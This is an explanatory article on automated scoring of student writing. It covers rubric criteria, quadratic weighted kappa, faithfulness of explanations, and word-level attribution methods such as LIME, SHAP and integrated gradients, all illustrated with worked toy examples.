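# Word-Level Explanations and Rubric Criteria in Automated Text Scoring

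## What scoring models do and what an explanation of a score is

Automated scoring is the use of computer programs to mark work that students produce in their own words, such as essays, short answers and transcripts of speech. These programs use a scoring model, which is trained to take a response as input and output a score. Testing agencies want these models because marking by people is slow and expensive. The National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP) measures what American students know in reading, mathematics and other subjects. Every year its contractors assemble teams of people who score millions of responses, according to *Committee on Standards, Design and Methodology* (2023), a set of meeting papers from NAEP's governing board, NAGB.

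Recent scoring models are mostly neural networks, and nobody can tell why one gave an essay a 2 just by inspecting the network. A common kind of explanation highlights the words in the essay that raised or lowered the score. Human raters, however, use a marking guide to look for evidence, organization or reasoning, which are not properties of individual words. Whether an explanation can connect the highlighted words to these qualities depends on what the model does with a response and on what people want from an explanation of its score.

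### Rubrics, traits and constructs

Raters work from a scoring guide, or rubric. *Automated and Human Scoring* (TIMSS & PIRLS International Study Center, 2024) explains that in TIMSS, an international study of mathematics and science achievement, the guide for each open question sets out what a response must do to earn credit, with descriptions and examples for every score point. The rater picks the score point whose description and examples fit the response. Each quality that raters must judge under the guide is a rubric criterion. The criteria are based on the construct, which is the ability or quality that the test's makers want to measure. If the construct is scientific reasoning, for example, good spelling should not earn credit.

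A holistic score rates the whole response with one number, while analytic scoring rates each aspect separately. In *Methods and perspectives for the automated analytic assessment of free-text responses*, Gombert borrows an example from the testing researcher S. A. Livingston, in which the scorer of a science question may award two points for a correct explanation of a phenomenon, one for the general principle behind it and one for a further valid example. Gombert criticizes holistic scores because they leave students guessing which parts of their answer were good. A trait score is a separate score for one criterion or group of criteria. Human raters gave the student writing that Hemenway and Wolfe (2026) studied in *Feature-Based Explainability of Transformer Scoring Models* two trait scores, one for Expression and one for Conventions.

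Consider a short question on when the school day should begin. The rubric gives one point for a claim, one for a relevant fact, and one for reasoning that links the fact to the claim. Response A reads:

> School should start at nine. Teenagers fall asleep late because their body clocks shift. A later start would therefore let students sleep enough.

Response B keeps the outer sentences and changes the middle one:

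> School should start at nine. School lunches cost more because food prices rose. A later start would therefore let students sleep enough.

A earns all 3 points. B earns 1, for the claim. B's middle sentence may well be true, and it uses "because" correctly, but the price of lunch has no bearing on when school should start. So B loses the point for a relevant fact, and also the reasoning point, since the middle sentence doesn't support the conclusion after "therefore". The two responses have identical first and last sentences, and both contain "because" and "therefore". Their scores differ because of how the middle sentence relates to the sentences around it.

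### From response to score

Suppose a testing agency has fine-tuned a scoring model for this question, meaning it took a language model already trained on large amounts of text and trained it further on student responses paired with raters' scores. The model then processes Response A as follows.

Software splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model starts with a vector (a list of several hundred numbers) for each token. These vectors pass through a stack of layers. In the attention step of a layer, as Morris, Holmes and colleagues (2024), in *Automated Scoring of Constructed Response Items in Math Assessment*, describe it, the model compares each vector in the sequence with every other and modifies it according to their similarity, so that the words around a word can influence its meaning. The vector that the model holds at a given layer is an activation.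 After the last layer the model needs one vector for the whole response, the pooled vector. Models of the BERT family, to which many scoring models belong, usually take the activation of a special classification token for this purpose; averaging over all tokens is another option. A small final component, the regression head, turns the pooled vector $v$ into a number:

$$\hat{s} = w \cdot v + b$$

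Here $w$ is a vector of learned weights and $b$ is a learned constant. If $\hat{s}$ is 2.8, the system rounds it and reports a 3. Some systems instead use a head with one output per possible mark and report the most probable mark.

Fine-tuning adjusts $w$, $b$ and the weights in the layers below to bring $\hat{s}$ closer to the raters' scores, usually by minimizing the squared difference over thousands of responses. Hemenway and Wolfe had about 13,000 responses to each of three writing prompts and trained a separate model for each combination of prompt and trait, six in all. *Automated Scoring for Reading Comprehension via In-context BERT Tuning* (2022), which describes an entry to a NAEP contest on reading questions, used more than 18,000 responses per question on average, each scored by one or two raters.

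This procedure does not require the text of the rubric. The raters applied the rubric, and the model receives only the scores they gave. Any property of a student's text that helps predict those scores can affect the model's weights. If students who reason well also tend to write "therefore", a model can reduce its error by giving higher scores to texts that contain the word.

The model could also, in principle, learn something better, which is to detect that a conclusion has no support. The token "therefore" starts with the same vector in A and in B, but the attention steps mix in information from the surrounding words, so its activations in the two responses can differ by the later layers. Researchers also look in the later layers for concept directions, which are vectors in activation space along which, they propose, a quality such as reasoning increases. A model's architecture alone doesn't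 show whether it has learned to use this context to tell A from B.

Working systems often have more parts than this. Morris and colleagues, who won a grand prize in NAEP's 2023 contest on mathematics questions, included students' answers to other parts of a problem in the input, because human raters had used those answers. They also used a simple classifier based on word counts before the network to identify some of the weak responses and automatically give them the lowest mark. An explanation of the network would not cover those responses, because the network never processed them.

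A prompted language model differs from a fine-tuned scoring model in its input and output. Someone writes a prompt that contains the question, the response and usually the rubric, and asks for a score. The model then generates text that includes the score as a digit. The layers in between do the same kind of work, but the final activation yields a probability for every token in the vocabulary, whereas the fine-tuned model's head yields a number on the marking scale. Setting this up does not require thousands of scored responses, and the rubric is now part of the input, although that does not guarantee that the score depends on it. *Interpretability from the Ground Up* (Kim, Hardy and colleagues, 2025) warns that language models are highly sensitive to superficial changes in prompts and input text. *Assessing the Reliability and Validity of Large Language Models for Automated Assessment* (2025)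 found that the models' agreement with human ratings of university essays was close to zero, and that most models' scores did not agree significantly across three repetitions of the prompt. Other prompts and other models may do much better, but an explanation of one such score has to allow for the possibility that the next run would have produced a different one.

### Agreement with raters

Researchers usually judge a scoring model by how well its scores agree with those of human raters, and their standard measure is quadratic weighted kappa (QWK). *Autoscoring Anticlimax* (2026), for example, pools 890 QWK values from studies that prompted or fine-tuned language models to score the same ten short-answer questions. On a scale with $N$ possible marks, let $O_{ij}$ be the number of responses to which the raters gave mark $i$ and the model mark $j$. Let $E_{ij}$ be the number to expect by chance,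 which is the raters' total for mark $i$ times the model's total for mark $j$, divided by the number of responses. Then

$$\kappa = 1 - \frac{\sum_{i,j} w_{ij}\,O_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j} w_{ij}\,E_{ij}}, \qquad w_{ij} = \frac{(i-j)^2}{(N-1)^2}$$

with the weights as in *How well can LLMs Grade Essays in Arabic?* (2025). The square makes a miss by two marks cost four times as much as a miss by one. The divisor $(N-1)^2$ cancels and only keeps the weights between 0 and 1. Perfect agreement gives a QWK of 1, chance agreement gives 0, and anything worse than chance is negative.

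In an imaginary set of 100 answers to the question about the school day, the raters give 10 answers a 0, and 30 each a 1, a 2 and a 3. Ten of the answers scored 1 are like response B, with a claim, an irrelevant fact, and an unsupported "therefore". A model gives all ten a 3 and matches the raters exactly on the other 90. Leaving out the common divisor, the observed disagreement is 10 × 2² = 40 and the disagreement expected by chance is 200, so QWK is 1 − 40/200 = 0.80. *Beyond Holistic Scores* (2026) adopts the conventional reading, which counts this as "almost perfect" agreement, even though the model gives full marks to every answer like B.

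A model that checks whether the fact supports the claim and a model that counts connectives could both reach a QWK of 1 if the sample contains no answers that they would score differently. The agreement table would then not distinguish them, because QWK compares only outputs, and many different computations can produce the same outputs on a given set of responses. QWK also doesn't compare the reasons for a total, so a 1 for a bare claim and a 1 for a relevant fact without a claim fall into the same cell of the table. Trait scores reduce this problem because each comparison covers one group of criteria, but a model for a reasoning trait can still rely on connectives.

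Hemenway and Wolfe make the same point about real models. Theirs agreed with the human trait scores at QWK values from about .78 to .89, but they insist that these figures do not show which observable qualities of writing go with a model's predictions. There is some history behind this caution, since older scoring programs relied on features such as vocabulary, punctuation and sentence length, and people could game them with gibberish that met the criteria, according to The Hechinger Report's *A smarter robo-grader*.

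The raters' scores are also imperfect. Two trained raters sometimes give the same response different marks, so a model partly learns to predict rater error. *Has Automated Essay Scoring Reached Sufficient Accuracy?* (Uto, 2026) calculates the QWK that an ideal model would reach if it predicted every response's true score but was compared with noisy human labels. Agreement between two raters, which researchers often treat as the ceiling, can underestimate that value because it includes both raters' errors, while the ideal model adds none of its own. QWK also depends on how the scores are distributed. *LLMs can Perform Multi-Dimensional Analytic Writing Assessments* (2025) warns that it can be misleadingly high or low when most scores bunch together.

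### Three things an explanation may be about

Ask why response B got a 1, and at least three different answers are in order.

One answer to why response B scored 1 concerns the quality of the response. B makes a claim, but the fact it gives is irrelevant and doesn't support the claim. This is true no matter who or what marked it. A second answer concerns the rater's reasons. She may have noticed that the fact about lunches was irrelevant, or she may have been tired, seen a short answer and given a low mark that happened to be right. A third answer concerns the model's computation, meaning which parts of the input and which steps inside the network made the output 1 rather than 3.

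People easily mistake one of these for another because they agree in favorable cases. They differ most visibly when the score is wrong. If a model gives B an undeserved 3, an account of B's quality can't explain the score, but an account of the model's computation can. A developer needs the second account to repair the model. Kim and colleagues argue that everyone who uses explanations of automated scores needs them to accurately reflect the mechanism behind the prediction. Test takers want grounds to trust or contest a score, developers want to find faults, and the teachers and officials who use the results want to know whether the scoring logic captures the rubric and the construct.

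The standard terms, faithfulness and plausibility, come from *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020). Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects the process by which the model reached its output, and plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to people. Researchers often measure plausibility by comparing the words an explanation highlights with the words human annotators highlighted (*Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, 2020).

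Suppose a crude model gives one point for a claim and one point each for "because" and "therefore". It correctly gives response A a 3. The accompanying explanation highlights "their body clocks shift" and says that the student supports the claim with a relevant fact. A teacher would accept this explanation, and it describes the response accurately. But it misdescribes how the model reached the score, since the model would have given a 3 to any response with a claim and those two words. *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) notes that an explanation can be plausible and objectively correct but still unfaithful if the model reached the same conclusion another way. An explanation that highlighted only "because" and "therefore" would be faithful, though the teacher would find it silly.

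The crude model's flaw shows only when response B replaces response A. If the model's score of 3 had depended on the relevant fact, removing that fact should have lowered the score, but the model still outputs 3. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) requires that any check on an explanation be able to refute it, and the swap can. The swap is less useful for confirming an explanation. A model that gave A a 3 and B a 1 might have judged relevance, or it might only have learned that words like "teenagers" and "asleep" go with high marks on this question and "lunches" does not.

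Asking people whether an explanation looks right cannot replace such a check. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that human judgment of an explanation measures its plausibility, since people who already understood how the model works would not need the explanation. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when its output is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon do better with the highlights than without them, because plausible highlights go with correct answers, but they would learn nothing true about how the system works. This warning matters for token attribution methods, which give each token a number for its share in the score, because their results are also shown as highlighted words.

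Jacovi and Goldberg also propose treating faithfulness as a matter of degree. An explanation simplifies the process it describes, so the two will differ on some inputs, and anyone looking for counterexamples will nearly always find one. They think it is more useful to ask which models, tasks and kinds of input an explanation is faithful enough for. For scoring, that could mean trusting an explanation method on one-sentence science answers but not on essays.

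### The 2023 NAEP math challenge

The contest that Morris and colleagues won treated accuracy and interpretation separately. Teams had to predict human scores on ten mathematics questions from grades 4 and 8, and aimed to come within 0.05 QWK of the agreement between human raters. A secondary award was open to teams that could clearly interpret their models in the context of the construct and had examined them for bias across student groups.

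Morris and colleagues reached the accuracy target on nine of the ten questions, and the Institute of Education Sciences' *NAEP Math Item Automated Scoring Data Challenge Results* (2023) reports only one question that could not be scored accurately. Kim and colleagues report that no submission met the criteria for interpretation. The organizers, Mark Schneider and John Whitmer of the Institute of Education Sciences, made a narrower claim in an article that Sobieski (2023) reposted to a mailing list. They wrote that none of the winning teams had "satisfactorily addressed the issue" of explaining their models' predictions.

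This is in slight tension with another contest rule. Judges examined each team's technical report first and assessed accuracy only if the report met requirements for transparency and fairness, so the winners must have passed. But a team can fully document its data, preprocessing and choice of network and still be unable to explain why a particular answer got a 2. Schneider and Whitmer wondered whether people could be as transparent about how they reach decisions as we now ask language models to be. A rater would probably point to the rubric and the response, which justifies the mark but doesn't show how the rater actually reached it.

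## How a score is divided among words

A token attribution method gives a token a positive number if the token raised the score compared with a baseline, and a negative number if it lowered it. The baseline is the substitute put in the token's place. Every method below needs one in some form, because a scoring model always processes a complete input and has no score for "Response A without the word *because*" until someone chooses a substitute. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, argue that no method is free of such choices and that many disagreements between methods result from them.

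In the formulas, $f(x)$ is the model's score for response $x$ before rounding. If a model has a separate output for each possible mark, an attribution explains only one of them, such as the output for a mark of 3.

A small imaginary scoring rule will make it possible to check each method by hand. Let $x_1$ be 1 if the response contains a fact and 0 if it doesn't, and let $x_2$ be 1 if the response contains a link between fact and claim. The score is

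$$f(x_1, x_2) = 2 \cdot x_1 \cdot x_2$$

This rule is stricter than the rubric for the question about the school day because a response with only a fact or only a link earns nothing. A response with both scores 2. How much of the 2 belongs to the fact?

### Deleting one token at a time

The simplest answer is to remove a token, run the model again and see how far the score falls:

$$d_i = f(x) - f(x_{\setminus i})$$

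Here $x_{\setminus i}$ is the response without token $i$. The crude model from the previous section gave one point for "because", so deleting the word from Response A lowers the score from 3 to 2 and gives the word a value of 1. In *The elephant in the interpretability room*, Bastings and Filippova (2020) describe removing a word either by leaving it out or by keeping its position and setting its embedding, the vector that represents the token in the model's input, to zero. The method takes $n + 1$ runs of the model for $n$ tokens.

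In *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016) deleted words from film reviews and measured how much this changed sentiment models' confidence in the correct label. Some words had negative importance, meaning that a model was more confident in the correct label without them. For example, one reviewer called a film flat but praised a "revelatory" performance in it, and deleting "revelatory" made the model more confident that the review was negative. Developers can use such cases to find words that mislead a model.

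Deletion can assign the wrong values when words depend on each other. Under the small rule, removing either the fact or the link lowers the score from 2 to 0. Each therefore gets a value of 2, for a total of 4 points in a response that earned 2. If a response instead contains two reasons and either is enough for the score, deleting one changes nothing, so both get 0. Li and colleagues also trained a program to find the smallest set of words whose removal changes the model's decision, which can identify words that matter only jointly.

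### LIME: a linear fit to many deletions

LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced, removes many words at once, in many random combinations. It first lists the distinct words of the response and represents the response as a row of ones. It then generates a large number of variants in which some of the ones have become zeros, deletes the corresponding words, and records the model's score for each variant. Finally it fits a linear model $g$ to these scores:

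$$g(z) = \phi_0 + \sum_i \phi_i z_i, \qquad \text{minimizing} \quad \sum_z \pi(z)\,\bigl(f(z) - g(z)\bigr)^2$$

In this formula, $z_i$ is 1 if the variant contains word $i$ and $\phi_i$ is the value assigned to that word. The weight $\pi(z) = \exp(-D^2/\sigma^2)$ makes variants count less the further they are from the original response, where $D$ is that distance and $\sigma$ sets how fast the weight falls. To keep the result readable, LIME allows only a fixed number of words to have a nonzero value. The fitted $g$ is a surrogate model, a simpler model trained to reproduce the scoring model's outputs, though only near one response. The list contains each distinct word once, so both occurrences of "start" in Response A are removed together and share one value.

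The small rule has four variants. The complete one scores 2 and the other three score 0, and no linear function fits all four exactly. If all four have equal weight, the best fit gives the fact and the link 1 each, with a constant of −0.5, and predicts 1.5 for the response that scored 2. If the empty variant has no weight because it is too far from the complete response, the fit passes exactly through the other three and gives each feature 2, the same value that deletion gave. The user's choice of $\sigma$ determines where between 1 and 2 the values fall.

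Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that a strongly nonlinear model may have no faithful linear explanation even close to the response, and they suggest reporting how well the explanation fits the model. They consider the method fairly robust to the random choice of variants. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019), however, warns that fitting a LIME explanation involves sources of uncertainty that users should not overlook.

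The method can still be useful for finding faults. Ribeiro and colleagues used LIME to examine a classifier that distinguished posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94 percent accuracy. They found that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either topic. "Posting" occurred in 22 percent of the training examples, and 99 percent of those were in the atheism class.

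### Shapley values: averaging over orders

In 1953, the game theorist Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to divide a team's winnings among its members. Applied to a response, the method starts from the baseline and adds the tokens one by one, crediting each with the resulting change in score. Since this change depends on which tokens are already there, the method repeats the process for every possible order and averages each token's credits.

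For the small rule there are two orders:

| Order | Credit to the fact | Credit to the link |
|---|---|---|
| Fact first, then link | $f(1,0) - f(0,0) = 0$ | $f(1,1) - f(1,0) = 2$ |
| Link first, then fact | $f(1,1) - f(0,1) = 2$ | $f(0,1) - f(0,0) = 0$ |
| Average | 1 | 1 |

Whichever word comes second gets both points, and each word comes second in half of the orderings, so each has a Shapley value of 1. The two values add up to the score of 2.

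For $n$ tokens, let $v(S)$ be the score when only the tokens in the set $S$ are present. The Shapley value of token $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \not\ni i} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

The sum runs over all sets that don't contain $i$. The fraction is the probability that, in a random order, exactly the tokens in $S$ come before $i$. Shapley proved that only this rule always satisfies four conditions: the values add up to the total, interchangeable players get equal values, a player who never changes the score gets zero, and the values for a weighted sum of two games are the same weighted sum of the values for each game. Under the small rule, the fact and the link are interchangeable, so these conditions alone give each a value of 1.

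The computation grows quickly with the number of words. Response A has 23 words, which form more than eight million subsets. Sarpong and Commey call exact calculation generally infeasible beyond about 20 features, so software has to estimate the values, for example from a random sample of orders.

SHAP is the name that Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, gave to Shapley values used for this purpose, and their paper connects them to LIME. If one replaces LIME's distance weights with

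$$\pi(z) = \frac{n-1}{\binom{n}{|z|}\,|z|\,(n-|z|)}$$

where $|z|$ is the number of words left in the variant, the linear fit returns exactly the Shapley values. The weight is infinite for the complete response and for the empty one, which forces the fit to match the model's score at both ends. With this weighting the small rule gives 1 and 1 again. LIME's usual weights are a matter of judgment and don't in general have this effect.

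### Integrated gradients

When the model's internals are accessible, one can also use its gradient, the rate at which the score changes when an input changes slightly. The gradient alone can be misleading. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of an output that rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, which suggests that $x$ doesn't matter, although the output would be 0 if $x$ were 0.

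Their method, integrated gradients, collects the gradient along the whole way from the baseline $x'$ to the input $x$:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\bigl(x' + \alpha(x - x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

The model's input is the baseline at $\alpha = 0$, the response at $\alpha = 1$, and a blend of the two in between.

For the small rule with baseline $(0,0)$ and input $(1,1)$, the blend at $\alpha$ is $(\alpha, \alpha)$. The derivative of $2x_1x_2$ with respect to $x_1$ is $2x_2$, which equals $2\alpha$ on this path. So

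$$\mathrm{IG}_1 = (1 - 0)\int_0^1 2\alpha\,d\alpha = 1$$

and by the same calculation $\mathrm{IG}_2 = 1$. The result matches the Shapley values, though the calculation had to extend the rule to inputs such as "half a fact", which no student could write.

Integrated gradients and Shapley values do not always match. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of the function $\min(x_1, x_2)$ with baseline $(0,0)$ and input $(1,3)$. Along the straight path from baseline to input, $x_1$ is the smaller number, so integrated gradients assign it the entire change of 1, while Shapley values give each variable half. The researchers call the preference for one result over the other "somewhat subjective".

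In practice, software replaces the integral with a sum over 20 to 300 steps, which "Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks" reports is accurate to within 5 percent. With 20 steps, the paper's summation formula gives 1.05 for each feature of the small rule. The method takes far less computation than exact Shapley values, but it requires gradients, whereas deletion, LIME and sampled Shapley values need only the model's outputs.

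### What the values add up to

Shapley values and integrated gradients both have a property that the literature calls completeness or local accuracy:

$$\sum_i \phi_i = f(x) - f(x')$$

Shapley values and integrated gradients both add up to the score minus the baseline score. For Shapley values, this is because the score changes from adding words one at a time, in any order, add up to that difference, so their averages over all orders do too. For integrated gradients, it follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus, since adding up the rate of change along a path gives the total change. Deletion doesn't guarantee this, as in the earlier example where the values totaled 4 for a 2-point response, and neither does LIME with its usual weights.

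Completeness means that word values can be read as score points. According to *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023), it "grounds the meaning of the magnitude and sign of attributions". If a scoring model gives a response 2.8 and the baseline 0.9, the word values add up to 1.9, and a word with a value of 0.4 accounts for 0.4 of those points. The highlights therefore explain the difference from the baseline, not the whole 2.8. A correct total does not show that the division among words is right, because integrating the gradient along any other path between the same two points gives the same total, usually with different values for the individual words.

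The values also depend on the baseline. Sarpong and Commey work this out for the product $x_1x_2$, and doubling their result gives the values for the small rule. With an empty response as the baseline, integrated gradients gave the fact and the link 1 each. With $(1,0)$, a response that has the fact but no link, they give the fact 0 and the link 2. Both results are valid, since the first divides the credit for writing both parts and the second measures what the student gained by adding a link to a fact that was already there.

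### What counts as a missing word

A black image is a fairly natural way to represent missing input for photographs, but text has no obvious equivalent. Removing "because" from Response A turns the middle sentence into "Teenagers fall asleep late their body clocks shift." If the score falls, the model may be responding to the missing connective or to the broken grammar, or it may be behaving erratically because the text is unlike its training data. Bastings and Filippova raise this last possibility as a known problem with deletion. The broken grammar is a particular problem with a model that scores Conventions, since the model should lower the score for an error that the deletion introduced.

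Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline that carries no signal and for which the model's output is near zero. For text they use embeddings of all zeros. They admit that this is not a valid input, but argue that training tends to give unimportant words short vectors, so a zero vector is the natural way to represent a word with no importance. This advice is harder to follow for a scoring model, because fine-tuning on student responses never includes an input made up of zero vectors, and nothing ensures that the model would give one the lowest mark. Another option is to replace every word with the mask token, the placeholder that stands in for hidden words when models of the BERT family are first trained to predict them. That training includes sentences with some words masked, but not responses made up entirely of mask tokens.

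SHAP instead compares a response with the average over a reference sample. For a linear model with independent features, Lundberg and Lee give the value of feature $i$ as its weight times the difference between $x_i$ and its average. Suppose that 60 percent of the sampled responses contain "because". Under the crude model, where the word is worth one point, "because" in Response A gets 1 − 0.6 = 0.4, compared with 1 when the baseline was an empty response. A response without the word gets −0.6 for leaving it out, but contains no word to highlight for that value.

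Another choice is whether the replacement words should fit the remaining text. Lundberg and Lee define SHAP values with a conditional expectation, the average score given the words that remain, which implies replacements that fit. To make the calculation practical, their approximations assume that the features are independent, which allows replacements that don't fit. Sarpong and Commey report a disagreement over this choice. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum recommend ignoring the fit in almost all cases, because otherwise a feature can get credit merely for being correlated with others. Aas, Jullum and Løland object that the model is then evaluated on inputs that never occur. Both arguments have merit for scoring. In "Teenagers fall asleep late because their body clocks shift", most words that fit in place of "because" are other causal connectives, such as "since" or "as". Substituting one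 of these keeps the sentence natural but hardly removes the causal link, so "because" may get almost no credit even if the link matters a great deal to the score.

### Why attention weights are a different quantity

Many published heatmaps show attention weights instead of attributions. An attention step mixes information from the tokens in the sequence into one token's vector, and the attention weights are the proportions of the mixture. They are never negative and always add up to 1, whatever the response's score, so they can't show whether a word lowered the score or by how many points. Each set of weights also describes only one of many steps. GPT-2, one of the models in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026), has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each, and every head has its own weights. Bastings and Filippova point out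 that the vectors being mixed may already contain information from other words, while attribution methods usually cover the entire computation from input to output.

The dispute began with *Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019). Jain and Wallace compared attention weights with gradients and with deletion in text classifiers that had a recurrent network and a single attention step. On film reviews, the average rank correlation, where 1 means the same ranking and 0 no relation, was about 0.37 with gradients and 0.30 with deletion. On a set of newsgroup posts, it was below 0.15 with both. They also replaced the attention weights of trained models with very different ones. In one negative review, the original weights emphasized "waste" and the substitutes emphasized "was", yet the output stayed at 0.01. They argued that a heatmap of either set of weights is misleading if both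 sets lead to the same prediction.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, found the correlations convincing but objected to how Jain and Wallace had replaced the attention weights. The parts of a model that compute these weights are trained together with the rest of it, but Jain and Wallace had substituted new weights separately for each text, without showing that any trained model would produce them. Wiegreffe and Pinter added that attention can still be *an* explanation when another exists. They also showed that some of the tests were uninformative. On one news dataset, a model forced to spread its attention evenly scored 0.960 on the F1 accuracy measure, against 0.964 for the normal model, so the normal model's attention weights could hardly have mattered.

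They then trained models to predict the same labels with deviant attention weights, and used each set of weights to guide a simpler network that processed each word in isolation. On film reviews, this network reached an F1 of 0.905 with the original weights, 0.863 with equal weights and only 0.700 with the deviant ones. The original weights apparently carried some information about which words matter. On medical records about anemia, however, the deviant weights did as well as the originals.

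Bastings and Filippova think the argument has mostly lost sight of its purpose. If a developer wants to know which input words mattered for a prediction, methods designed to measure exactly that already exist, and they see no compelling reason to use attention instead.​

Their case is strong for scoring, where the question is usually how many points a word contributed, and attention weights don't contain the answer.

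*Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* calls the wider question contested and notes that the earlier studies mostly used classifiers, not models that generate text. Two other papers give reasons for caution with larger models. *In Transformer We Trust?* (2026) reports that attention becomes more diffuse in deeper layers, which makes it hard to trace a prediction back to particular tokens. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) cites experiments in which researchers removed attention heads and found that those with the highest average weights were not necessarily the most important for performance.

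### From tokens to words and sentences

A teacher doesn't want to read values for pieces of words, so software has to combine them into one value per word. Integrated gradients gives a value to each number in a token's starting vector, so the software first adds those values to get the token's value.

*ExASAG* (Törnqvist, Mahamud and colleagues, 2023) presents a system for short exam answers that combines token values into values for words and sentences. A word's value is the sum of its tokens' values. A sentence's value is the average of its words' values, leaving out stopwords (very common words such as "the" and "of").

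Adding token values preserves the total but hides conflicts between tokens. A word whose two tokens have values of +0.5 and −0.5 gets a 0, just like a word that had no effect. Törnqvist and colleagues mention such conflicts, and also suspect that sums favor longer words, which consist of more tokens. If the word values in each sentence are averaged instead, the sentence values no longer add up to the score minus the baseline score. A long sentence that contributed 1.2 points over twelve words gets the same 0.1 as a short one that contributed 0.3 over three. Leaving out stopwords can matter even more when the criterion is reasoning, because many standard stopword lists include "because". Under the crude model, the sentence value would then omit the word that earned the point.

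Even when the values of a passage's words are simply added, the total can differ from the value the passage would get as a single unit. Suppose that the fact in the small rule counts as present only if both "clocks" and "shift" appear. The score now requires three pieces, the two words and the link. These are interchangeable, so each has a Shapley value of 2/3. The fact's two words therefore total 4/3, and the link gets 2/3. When the fact was a single piece, it and the link each got 1. The scoring rule is the same in both cases, but the fact gains a third of a point because it is divided into two words.

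One way around this is to treat whole sentences as the pieces from the start. Response A has three sentences, which form eight possible subsets, so computing exact Shapley values takes only eight runs of the model. Removing a whole sentence also leaves the others grammatical, although a "therefore" may lose the premise it depends on.

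## Whether word-level importance can express a rubric criterion

Suppose a heatmap gives "because" in Response A a value of 0.4. A teacher can read this as 0.4 points compared with the baseline, but she will also want to know what the points are for. They could be for reasoning, for grammar, or for something the rubric never mentions. There is an argument that word values can't answer her question, however accurately the software computes them:

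1. Many rubric criteria concern how parts of a response relate to each other, the response as a whole, its fit to the task, or something the student left out.
2. A token attribution gives one number per token, for one score.
3. Such a list shows where the score is sensitive to the text. It doesn't show which quality the model judged or what rule it applied.

If all of this is true, a token attribution alone can't show that a score reflects such a criterion. The argument is much weaker for some criteria than for others, so it helps to sort the criteria before testing the argument.

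### Four kinds of criteria

| Kind of criterion | What the rater has to look at | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Local | One word or short phrase | Is the word spelled correctly? |
| Relational | Two or more parts together | Does the fact support the claim? |
| Global | The whole text, or the text and the task | Does the thesis answer the prompt? |
| About omissions | What the response lacks | Is there any evidence at all? |

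Real rubrics mix these kinds of criteria. *When LLM Essays Outscore Student Essays* (2026) includes a 100-point rubric for Korean student writing with 16 criteria. One requires a global judgment of how well the thesis fits the prompt, awarding 5 points if it fits well, 3 if parts of it don't, and 1 if the essay largely deviates. Sentence cohesion is relational. Evidence sufficiency belongs to two kinds, because a rater must find evidence that bears on the thesis and then notice how much is missing.

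Response B lost its points on a relational criterion. No word in "School lunches cost more because food prices rose" is wrong. If the question had asked why the cafeteria raised its prices, the same sentence might have earned the point for a relevant fact. If a good model gives B a 1, the words in this sentence will probably have values near zero. But such values could mean that the model treated the fact as irrelevant, treated it as false, or ignores the middle of a response.

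Paragraph order is even harder to express through word importance, because shuffling the paragraphs leaves every word in the essay. A model might give one point for each of three paragraphs and a fourth if all three are present in a sensible order. The paragraphs contribute equally to the original essay's score of 4, so each gets a Shapley value of 4/3. After shuffling, the score is 3 and each gets 1. The teacher sees three highlighted paragraphs both times, slightly paler after shuffling, with no sign that the order is the problem.

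Hill, Hill and colleagues (2025), in *OrdShap*, trace this to attribution methods' shared assumption that the order of the features is fixed. In their toy example, a hat is worth 3 if drawn after a bag and nothing if drawn before it. Three hats, a bag and two right-hand gloves, drawn in that order, are worth nothing, and every Shapley value is zero. With the bag first, the same items would be worth 9. Their method also runs the model on reordered inputs and gives each item a second number for how the output changes as the item moves later. That would show that the order of paragraphs affects a score, but not why, since a model that simply gives more weight to opening sentences would also produce position effects.

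Attributions that don't change when sentences are shuffled can also be faithful to the model. In the older essay scorers that *AES Systems Are Both Overstable And Oversensitive* (2021) tested, shuffling sentences barely changed the attributions and changed the scores by only 2 to 10 percent. Farag, Yannakoudakis and Briscoe (2018), in *Neural Automated Essay Scoring and Coherence Modeling for Adversarially Crafted Input*, had also found such systems poorly suited to catching grammatical but incoherent sequences of sentences. A heatmap's failure to show the effect of order doesn't matter if the model ignores order, but it becomes a serious omission when the model improves and starts to judge organization.

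Word-level explanations can't highlight missing evidence because there are no words to mark. Suppose a student writes only "School should start at nine" and earns 1 point out of 3. With an empty response as the baseline, the word values explain the point the student earned but not the two points the student missed. Written scoring instructions can easily cover missing evidence. The essay-scoring prompt in *Using Evidence-Centered Design to Guide Prompt Engineering in Measurement* (2026) instructs the model to record "the absence of a feature when that absence matters for the score".

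Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *What is Missing?*, study the same problem in image classifiers. A network may recognize an Irish setter partly by the absence of features typical of other breeds, but an attribution for a picture of a setter can highlight only what is in the picture. So they also compute the attribution for "Irish setter" on pictures of other dogs, where features that count against a setter get negative values. One could do the same with a scoring model that has one output per mark. The output for a mark of 1 may be high for the bare claim because evidence is missing. The attribution for that output on Response A should then give "body clocks shift" negative values. Hesse and colleagues caution that a negative value doesn't guarantee that the model relies on an absence, and they leave tasks more complex than their simple image experiments to future work.

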